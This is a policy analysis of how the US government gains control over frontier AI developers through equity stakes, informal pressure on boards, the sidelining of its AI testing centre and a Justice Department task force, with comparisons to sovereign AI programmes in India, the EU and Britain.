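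Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorized and void. It would be hard to bring that question before a judge, because Intel agreed to the terms and federal courts rarely let taxpayers sue merely because they object to how the government spends money. Congress is more likely to act. Democrats won control of it in the November midterms, and some had already asked for documents about MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate the stakes in 2027.

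### Proposals for AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the first to suggest a government stake in the AI developers. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that he pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a national wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI brings. By July the *Financial Times* was reporting a plan for each leading AI company to contribute 5 percent of its equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

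Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. Sanders wants the fund to block decisions that could harm the public as well as share profits. The companies would surely argue in court that the tax is in effect a taking of private property.

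Trump warmed to the general idea within days. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner of the AI companies. He also said that he had been considering government investment in them for over a year, and that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. He described the plan largely as a way to make AI more popular. Officials had talked with the companies about voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns possibly going to households as dividends.

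Trump also said he had spoken to all the companies. But a source told Reuters in early July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Both statements could be true if Trump talked to Anthropic about other things. Anthropic now has another reason to be careful, because its shares began trading in November. Giving the government new shares would dilute public investors' holdings, and some of them might sue.

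On 23 November Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, but worried that the government could face accusations of insider trading. A day later he told the *New York Post* that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December the news site Semafor reported that officials thought people should take his remarks seriously. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that the White House had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and that no details had emerged about the size, structure or timing of a stake.

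The government could not acquire a stake in Nvidia the way it did in Intel, because Nvidia has no comparable grants to convert into shares. Buying 10 percent of the company would cost about $400 billion, or 45 times the government's investment in Intel. This estimate assumes a market value of about $4 trillion, as implied by a 31 percent rise on 23 November that added nearly $1 trillion. The administration could instead ask for shares in return for something Nvidia wants, such as permission to export, but that would give officials an even larger interest in approving exports than the revenue share does.

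None of these proposals had become a deal by early December 2026. The table compares them with the arrangements already made.

| Arrangement | Status | Money for the government | Say over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | Agreed in August 2025 | 9.9 percent of any gains | Must vote with the board, with three exceptions |
| US Steel golden share | Agreed in 2025 | None | Veto over certain decisions |
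| Nvidia's H200 sales to China | Agreed in December 2025; Nvidia has stopped shipping | 25 percent of sales | None |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposal | 5 percent of each leading developer | Depends on the type of share |
| Sanders's fund | Proposed law | 50 percent of the largest AI companies | Votes and board seats |
| Nvidia stake | Idea that Trump has floated | Unknown | Unknown |

### What 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth

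On 12 November CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At the reported valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about seven times what the government invested in Intel.

To give the government a 5 percent stake by creating new shares, OpenAI would have to issue one for every 19 that already exist. The government would pay nothing for them, so the company's total value would not rise, and existing investors' combined holdings would fall from $1.25 trillion to about $1.19 trillion. To give Sanders's fund half of the company, OpenAI would have to issue as many new shares as already exist, and existing investors would lose $625 billion.

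Divided among roughly 130 million American households, $62.5 billion is about $480 each. But households could not spend that money unless the fund sold its shares or OpenAI paid dividends. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

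If OpenAI made a taxable profit of $100 billion a year, it would pay $21 billion in corporate tax at the current federal rate of 21 percent. If it paid out the remaining $79 billion as dividends, a 5 percent government stake would bring in just under $4 billion, or about $30 per household. The government would get over five times as much from the existing tax. A 50 percent stake would bring in $39.5 billion, or about $300 per household.

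A 5 percent stake would carry about 5 percent of the votes as ordinary shares and none as nonvoting shares. Even ordinary shares would not secure a seat on OpenAI's board, because the company's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors under the structure adopted in October 2025. If the government accepted terms like those of its Intel deal, it would have to use its votes to support those directors.

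A fund with exactly 50 percent of the votes could defeat any ordinary resolution and would need the support of only one small shareholder to pass one. It still might not control OpenAI unless Congress also changed the foundation's right to appoint directors, which is presumably one reason Sanders's bill provides for board seats.

Altman has an obvious reason to offer 5 percent, because a government that owns part of OpenAI has less reason to harm it. A small voluntary gift might also make a compulsory 50 percent seem unnecessary. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". An executive who believes that could consider a stake worth $62.5 billion a reasonable price for reducing the risk.

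### Influence without shares

A government can also gain influence by guaranteeing a company's loans. It promises to repay the lender if the company cannot, so the lender charges less interest. If a developer borrows $20 billion to build a data centre and a federal guarantee lowers the interest rate by two percentage points, the developer saves $400 million a year. In return, officials could require the developer to reserve computing power for federal agencies, or to ask permission before selling the site.

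The government gains power if the borrower gets into difficulty, because it can then demand something in return for each concession. The Energy Department agreed in 2025 to defer loan payments from Lithium Americas, a mining company, and received warrants to buy 5 percent of it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing behind the company's chips. She withdrew the suggestion after a public backlash.

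Officials can also offer help with exports. In mid-November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan builds on a Commerce Department programme that sells packages of American chips, models and other products to foreign buyers, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists the possible benefits as faster export licences, government support abroad and federal financing.

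The department then selected 33 groups of companies from 78 applications. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead the groups, and that selection brings government support but no contracts. Companies that join give up no shares, but they receive benefits they could lose. The department that grants those benefits also writes export rules, and in June it sent the letter that shut down Fable 5. Anthropic was on the reported list while the Pentagon was still excluding it from defence work as a security risk, which shows how little the government's policies fit together.

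A possible case of government influence without ownership is Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, though its account has not been verified here. It reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and that the company's chairman indicated on 17 November that Nvidia did not intend to bring him back. According to the title, Nvidia reinstated him after Trump intervened.

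Six days later Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. Trump had publicly called for his return, and Vice President JD Vance had contacted directors to argue for it. The administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national security concerns. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

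Trump may have exaggerated his part. Employees and investors had also campaigned for Huang, and the directors had seen the share price fall. The directors said they had spoken with Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour. But no investor could have offered the government's assurance about national security. Nvidia also depends on export licences and was part of a federal investigation into chip smuggling, so its board had good reason to listen to the president. The government owned no shares in Nvidia at the time. It owns 9.9 percent of Intel, but has promised to vote for whichever directors Intel's board nominates.

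### Referee and player

DeHaven's main objection to the stakes is that the government is supposed to be neutral between companies. It regulates them and buys from them, so owning part of one gives it a reason to favour that company over its competitors. The R Street Institute adds that companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians than into making better products. It also argues that if officials can use a share to keep a steel plant open, they could use a stake in an AI developer to influence its models' outputs.

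David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, similarly warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that officials could use state-controlled AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. He joked, however, that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about AI.

Sacks and R Street worry mostly about government control, which nonvoting shares would not provide. Their objection is much stronger against Sanders's plan, which gives the fund votes and board seats so that it can influence decisions. The objection is strongest against a golden share, since officials can use a veto without persuading any other shareholder.

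DeHaven's objection applies even to nonvoting shares, because their value also rises and falls. Suppose the government had owned 5 percent of Anthropic in June 2026, when the company was worth $1 trillion, and the suspension of Fable 5 cut that value by a tenth. The government would have lost $5 billion by enforcing its own order. If it had owned shares only in OpenAI, it might have gained from the same order. Trump's worry about insider trading also applies, since officials would know about export rules and suspensions before other investors did.

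Under Altman's plan, all the leading companies would contribute the same percentage, so the government would have less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. But the government would still have a reason to protect established companies from newcomers, and to avoid safety rules that would lower profits across the industry.

Owning shares in AI companies would add to the government's existing conflict of interest. Trump said the fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking about Huang, at a time when the government owned no Nvidia shares. He personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. Both parties want a strong economy before an election, and AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market.

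The case for sharing the gains does not depend on trusting any particular government. Sanders argues that developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that the public produced, so the public should own part of the result. Dolan cites the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who warns that some governments may face mass job losses without the tax revenue to deal with them. Shares would help because they gain value when income shifts from workers to owners.

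R Street would rather use broad taxes than government stakes, and the earlier calculation supports this once a company is profitable. Before then, a stake can gain value even though the company owes no tax on profits. OpenAI's valuation rose by about $400 billion between March and November while the company was losing money, and a 5 percent stake would have gained nearly $20 billion on paper. The government would also share in any fall. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer", which describes a purchased stake better than a donated one, since a gift costs taxpayers nothing at first. But once millions of households expected an AI dividend, politicians would find it harder to let a failing developer go bankrupt.

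An independent fund could limit these problems. Congress would have to authorize it, require equal contributions of nonvoting shares from all large developers, and set a formula for paying the proceeds to the public. Trustees whom the president could not easily dismiss would decide when to sell the shares, and regulators would have no access to the fund's plans. The Intel deal has few of these protections. The Commerce Department negotiated the deal and owns the shares, and it also licenses many of the chip industry's exports.

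A shareholder's vote is a poor way to stop a company from doing something dangerous, even with half of the shares, although Sanders would object that a fund without votes cannot stop it. The government can vote only in companies where it holds shares, and directors can make most decisions without asking shareholders. A safety law would apply to every developer, and a company could challenge an order under it in court.

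## Which checks weaken under gradual control

A company can challenge a government order in court only if the government issues one. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills in 1952, the owners sued and won. Ten years later, President Kennedy wanted US Steel to cancel a price rise of $6 a ton. He denounced the company at a press conference, the Pentagon steered contracts to steelmakers that had kept their old prices, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. US Steel gave way within three days. No court ruled on the episode because Kennedy had not issued an order that the company could challenge.

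It is hard to say how much Kennedy's pressure mattered. Inland Steel, a smaller competitor, had refused to raise its prices, so US Steel might have had to reverse its increase anyway. The same uncertainty applies to most cases in which a company does what officials want without an order.

### Complying before an order

Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a new model, and the developer thinks that refusing carries a 10 percent chance of a suspension like Fable 5's, which lasted 18 days. Anthropic's reported revenue in July 2026 was $65 billion a year, or about $180 million a day. If one model earns a third of that, an 18-day suspension costs almost $1.1 billion, and the expected cost of refusing is about $107 million. A developer that cared only about money would accept any request that cost it less than that. It might do so even if sure of winning in court, because companies can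 rarely recover lost sales from the government.

American law firms faced a similar choice in 2025, when President Trump issued orders that restricted certain firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. Nine others made agreements with the president and promised a combined $940 million of free legal work. Eight of those nine had never received an order, so they had none to challenge in court.

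AI developers may be starting to do the same. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major launches. Early access is officially voluntary, but developers who saw what happened to Fable 5 may be reluctant to refuse it.

The clearest recent case is Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive in November. Nvidia said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, notes that Nvidia did not name the officials or explain the basis for their assurance, and that federal investigations were still under way. Semafor reported that Trump had joined a board meeting by phone to argue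 for Huang. Trump did not confirm this, but he told CNBC "I made the deal" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *'I made the deal'*).

In *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), a corporate governance expert says Huang's return became inevitable once the board was no longer legally vulnerable. If that is right, the government's offer of protection mattered more than any threat. The offer also left nobody with a reason to sue, because the directors had agreed and the share price had jumped.

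Private contact between officials and companies is not improper in itself. Regulators phone companies every day, and a private warning can spare a company a more harmful public order. Such contact becomes dangerous when the officials also control something else the company needs, such as an export licence, and outsiders cannot find out what the two sides said.

### Courts and informal pressure

The Constitution forbids some pressure of this kind. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the books, and a police officer visited him to check what he had done about them. The Supreme Court held that the commission was running a system of censorship, even though it had no power to ban a book.

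The main modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its regulatory violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks letters urging them to reconsider their ties with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that her alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its speech.

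Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An AI developer could easily prove that the Commerce Department has power over it, but the other three factors depend on what officials said, often in unrecorded calls.

The *Vullo* rule also protects only speech. A developer would have a good claim if officials pressed its chief executive to stop criticizing the government. But if they pressed it to delay a launch or give up shares, it would first have to persuade a judge that the decision was a form of expression. A developer that had to hand over shares to get a licence might instead cite *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), which limits what officials may demand in return for a building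 permit, but courts have mostly confined that rule to cases about land.

Other people affected by the pressure can sue, as the NRA did, but they have to prove that the pressure caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and the users could not trace particular removals to the officials. Customers waiting for a delayed AI model would have the same difficulty, since developers also delay models when their own tests go badly.

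Even a developer with a strong case may get little relief. In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo, ruling that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Federal officials are even better protected, because the statute under which the NRA sued covers state officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages from federal officers for retaliation against speech. A developer could still ask a judge to stop the pressure, but it may have changed its plans by then.

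The company usually knows best what officials said, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing it. Anthropic's partial success against the Pentagon shows that litigation still works when officials act openly, since the company had public posts and a signed designation to show the judges.

### The government's testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, still operates but has lost much of its independence through a series of small decisions. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started days earlier, to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials blamed this on the administration's feud with Anthropic. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models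 while agencies carried out the new executive order. The next director left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

On 12 October, The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a White House official who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

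Some people told AP that placing the centre closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or hide the centre's findings to please the industry. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders can't check because the centre no longer publishes its reports.

The loss would have mattered in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic could reply to the Commerce Department's letter that the department's own testers had praised its safeguards. Testers who answer to the White House might be slower to contradict a decision it supports. Private evaluators don't replace government testers because, as AP notes, developers can limit their access or do without them.

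### The Justice Department's task force

Prosecutors can also restrain companies and officials, provided they choose their cases without political interference. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a memorandum creating a Super Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department, which he announced on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommends which kinds to pursue first, and represents the department in dealings with the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

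The memorandum asks prosecutors to notify the task force when they seek to open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the process is not supposed to slow cases, and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency, such as when they might lose evidence.

According to National Law Review, prosecutors apparently do not need the task force's approval, but it expects that having to notify the task force will slow investigations. It adds that a company's lawyers can now make their case to the task force as well as to the prosecutor handling it. Large departments often coordinate this way. Federal prosecutors have long needed permission from Washington to bring racketeering charges, which is stricter than requiring notification.

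The task force includes the Antitrust Division, which might investigate a frontier developer. The task force also works with a White House body whose members want the developers' cooperation. This arrangement creates a risk that a prosecutor could drop a case after an unrecorded conversation, without the public knowing the case existed. Nothing published so far suggests that this has happened.

The task force has also absorbed an earlier one, which then-Attorney General Pam Bondi set up in January to challenge state AI laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* quotes her aim of leaving companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". State laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to publish safety information even if federal officials don't want it public. If the Justice Department defeated those laws, the public would depend more on federal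 officials who have already stopped one source of reports.

### Staff, competitors and reporters

Employees have stopped a military AI project before. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. In February 2026 hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to defend the two restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep. Both companies still agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

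One resignation may have achieved more than the second letter. AP notes that President Trump made a series of AI policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer quit with a warning about the technology's dangers, though the timing does not prove that the resignation caused them. Staff will lose bargaining power if AI takes over more of their work, one of the fears behind scenarios of AI-enabled coups.

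Competition between developers survives under gradual control and benefits customers, who could still buy models from OpenAI or Google when the government cut off Fable 5. But competition can also weaken a company's power to refuse, because the government can turn to another developer, as the Pentagon quickly did when it replaced Anthropic. Five companies that accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term offer no more protection against surveillance than one.

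Reporters have uncovered most of what the public knows about these arrangements. They learned of the changes at CAISI and the president's call to Nvidia's board from anonymous sources. AP's sources withheld their names to protect people still working at CAISI. Such reporting is a check, but it fails whenever the few people who know something keep quiet.

### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, a gain of nine, and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The House total was not final at the end of November because Minnesota still had to recount one district, with certification due on 8 December, and Louisiana had two runoffs set for 12 December. These results could not change control of the House. NPR's *The midterms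 were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won the House vote by 56 percent to 42.

From 3 January 2027, Democrats can issue subpoenas instead of sending letters that officials ignore. Several have already said what they will investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' nominee for speaker, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Some Republicans have questions too. Senator John Curtis asked who in the government had weighed in on Huang's return and what they told the board. Such questions are useful against informal pressure because a witness under oath can describe a conversation that left no written record.

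Congressional investigations can take years. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the matter for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges.

Changing the law is harder. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and they are 11 votes short of that in the Senate and about 31 short in the House. They also disagree about what they want, with ideas ranging from technical standards to bank-style federal charters for AI companies, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

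The election result was not a vote against government control of AI. The Nvidia affair came afterwards, so voters could not have judged it. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026) notes that most voters wanted stronger government oversight of AI in a Reuters-Ipsos poll published in October. Senior House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. No law requires the companies to agree, but the Democrats will soon have subpoena power, so here too the companies may comply without an order.

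### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for compliance without orders would be for Congress to require any official who asks a developer to delay or restrict a model to do so in writing, cite a legal power, and send a copy to the relevant committees. Federal law already makes officials disclose private contacts with interested parties during formal, trial-like proceedings. A written-request rule would be hard to enforce, because an official could still telephone and a company hoping for a favour would not report the call.

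Publishing contract terms would help citizens see what the Pentagon may do with a model. It can also lead to better terms, as it did after critics read the extracts from OpenAI's agreement. But a term such as "all lawful purposes" means little to readers who cannot see how government lawyers interpret the law. Anyone could read Section 215 of the Patriot Act, yet until Edward Snowden leaked the evidence in 2013, few people knew that officials used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the programme.

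If a statute set the criteria for holding back a model, a developer could refuse a request that fell outside them. At present even the administration's policies can be hard to find. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were still trying to obtain one of them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her plan would give the government more formal power over developers, but a developer could read the standards and argue in court that it had met them. Criteria written in 2027 could be out of date by 2028, and officials could still use licences that the law did not cover to get what they wanted.

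In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that an independent fund hold the government's stakes without voting rights, which would limit the influence that comes with public ownership. Kalash would also require the government to buy AI through open tenders with audit trails, and would give companies no protection from antitrust or liability law. None of these measures would have changed anything at Nvidia, where the government had no shares.

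Reports to Congress make gradual control easier to see but do not stop it. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Officials can also classify the important parts of a report, so most members never read them.

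An expiry date is a stronger check because the president must ask Congress to renew the power. But Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times, often as part of must-pass bills. An expiry date also doesn't limit favours that need no statute, such as the assurance to Nvidia's board.

### The checks under each path

A government project usually removes checks openly, and they are then hard to rebuild because the state has absorbed the companies and may hide what it does with the models. Gradual control leaves the companies, courts and committees in place, so most checks are easier to restore once someone notices they have weakened. The ratings below are judgements, since no country has yet run a project to build AGI and gradual control of frontier AI is only a few years old.

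| Check | How visibly it weakens in a government project | How easily it could be restored after a project | How visibly it weakens under gradual control | How easily it could be restored under gradual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Visible at the takeover, hidden in later disputes over secrets | Hard, because the evidence stays classified | Hard to see, because there may be no order to contest | Moderate, if Congress requires written orders and fast appeals |
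| Legislature | Visible if Congress votes, hidden if officials disguise the spending | Hard once the project holds the strongest models | Slow to show, as officials adapt old powers | Fairly easy to investigate, hard to legislate over a veto |
| Elections | The project is visible but its uses may not be | Hard while the uses stay secret | Hard to see, because voters rarely hear of private requests | Moderate, if investigations expose them in time |
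| Competition | Obvious at once | Very hard, since the state would have to rebuild private developers | Partly visible, as rivals survive but accept the same terms | Fairly easy while several strong developers remain |
| Power to refuse | Obvious at once | Very hard without private developers | Mostly hidden, because companies have reason to keep quiet | Moderate, if the law narrows officials' discretion over licences |
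| Employees and whistleblowers | Partly visible, since secrecy rules are public but complaints are not | Hard without new legal protection | Partly visible through letters and resignations | Moderate, but harder as AI replaces staff |
| Independent testers | Visible when outside access ends | Moderate, if Congress creates a cleared outside body | Gradual, as reports stop appearing | Fairly easy, with secure funding and a duty to publish |
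| Press | Visible as secrecy, though not what it conceals | Hard until officials declassify records | Hard to see, because reporters depend on leaks | Fairly easy, if officials must publish requests and contracts |

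## How other governments take control

When the US government cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, customers in India and Europe also lost the model, and their governments had no say. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so other governments have few companies of their own to direct. They have mostly tried to fund a domestic alternative or buy a share of what American companies are building.

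### India: computing power in return for shares

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government launched in 2024, pays for chips and research to produce Indian AI models. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion, according to *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026). The mission has chosen 12 organizations to develop models. It covers up to 40 percent of their computing costs, according to *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* (Raj).

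The best-known of the 12 is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023. The government allocated it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* In return, Sarvam issued the government debentures (a form of debt) that must later convert into shares. The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, citing the *Economic Times*, says officials expected the debentures to convert into a 1 to 2 percent stake during Sarvam's $300 million funding round. At the round's $1.5 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the conversion.

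A stake that small would give the government almost no say as a shareholder. According to Sharma and Goel's *Why Sarvam's unicorn round is a test case*, the IT company HCLTech paid $150 million for 10.46 percent in the same round. The government's main leverage over Sarvam is the subsidized computing power, which the company still needs in order to train a much larger model.

So far officials have used that hold lightly. In November critics complained that Sarvam, which the government had picked to build an Indian model, was also selling access to Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, replied that this broke none of the mission's principles and that AI companies need revenue. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, he also says that the government itself uses such open models because they keep data in the country.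 His tolerance therefore isn't strong evidence of a hands-off policy, because Sarvam was doing something the ministry likes.

India has gone further with a smaller company, Soket AI. On 1 December Soket announced that the government was putting $21 million into its $27 million funding round, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. The money will convert into shares, at a discount, when Soket next sells shares at a set price. The government could therefore supply 78 percent of this round and still end up with a small stake. If new investors valued Soket at $500 million and added $300 million, and the government's discount were 20 percent, its $21 million would buy shares worth about $26 million, or roughly 3 percent of the company.

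According to Hindustan Times, Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, doubts that any of this will produce a national champion. Like jhallard, he argues that researchers can leave. India also risks the conflict of interest that DeHaven sees in the US government's stakes in companies. More than 200 companies have shown interest in the mission's next phase, and by the time the ministry chooses among them, it may own shares in some of their competitors.

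### The European Union: buying time in private data centres

The European Union is trying to get large AI data centres built on its territory by promising to be their customer. On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes, measured in H100-equivalent chips.

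| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money later, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU has committed only €1 billion, for the first phase. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states must at least match each EU contribution, so ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives a total of up to €10 billion in public funding. The EU's share also may not exceed 17 percent of a site's spending on computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend almost €6 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

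The public authorities use this money to buy computing time, not shares. They commit to the purchase in advance at a fixed price and start paying only when the site is ready to operate. The private consortium pays to build and run the site.

In exchange, the authorities get a veto over some of the consortium's decisions. A public governance body must approve major changes to a site's ownership, finances or purpose. It must also approve any agreement to give a non-EU customer access if it raises security concerns, and this screening covers capacity that American cloud companies resell. Each consortium's lead company must be under European control, and the rules count a foreign-held golden share as a possible form of foreign control.

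But the contracts give the authorities no power like the Defense Production Act's priority orders. If they want a whole site for a large training run, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it, by mutual agreement.

The project is running late. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites from November to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites moved to 3 December, and on 25 November it was extended again to 30 December, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the earlier delay very regrettable but hoped that projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia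 espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). No consortium had won a contract by early December.

Some bidders are reconsidering. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews with industry sources, reports that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models, and that bidders worry about relying on EU money nobody has approved yet. But when the Commission first asked for expressions of interest, it expected four or five proposals and received 77.

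National governments are also involved on the selling side. Spain's government belongs to the consortium behind the Spanish bid, along with Catalonia's government, Banco Santander and Telefónica, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Spain is also one of the 18 member states that will buy computing time, so if its bid wins, it will be both a buyer and a member of the consortium selling to it.

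Even if all seven sites reach their minimum full size, together they would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about 2 percent of the largest national project that Berg and Ho considered. The sites would also depend on American suppliers. El Derecho notes that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and the tender encourages but does not require European chips.

### Britain: a small fund and voluntary tests

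Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the sale of an AI company on security grounds, but it came too late to apply to Google's purchase. Anyone acquiring more than 25 percent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work now needs approval first.

Britain's sovereign AI programme is an attempt to own part of future AI development. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 proposed a government unit to maximize the country's stake in frontier AI, partly by investing in companies and offering them public computing time. In June 2025 the government allotted the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. That sum is useful for start-ups, but it would buy only about 0.05 percent of OpenAI at the valuation reported in November 2026.

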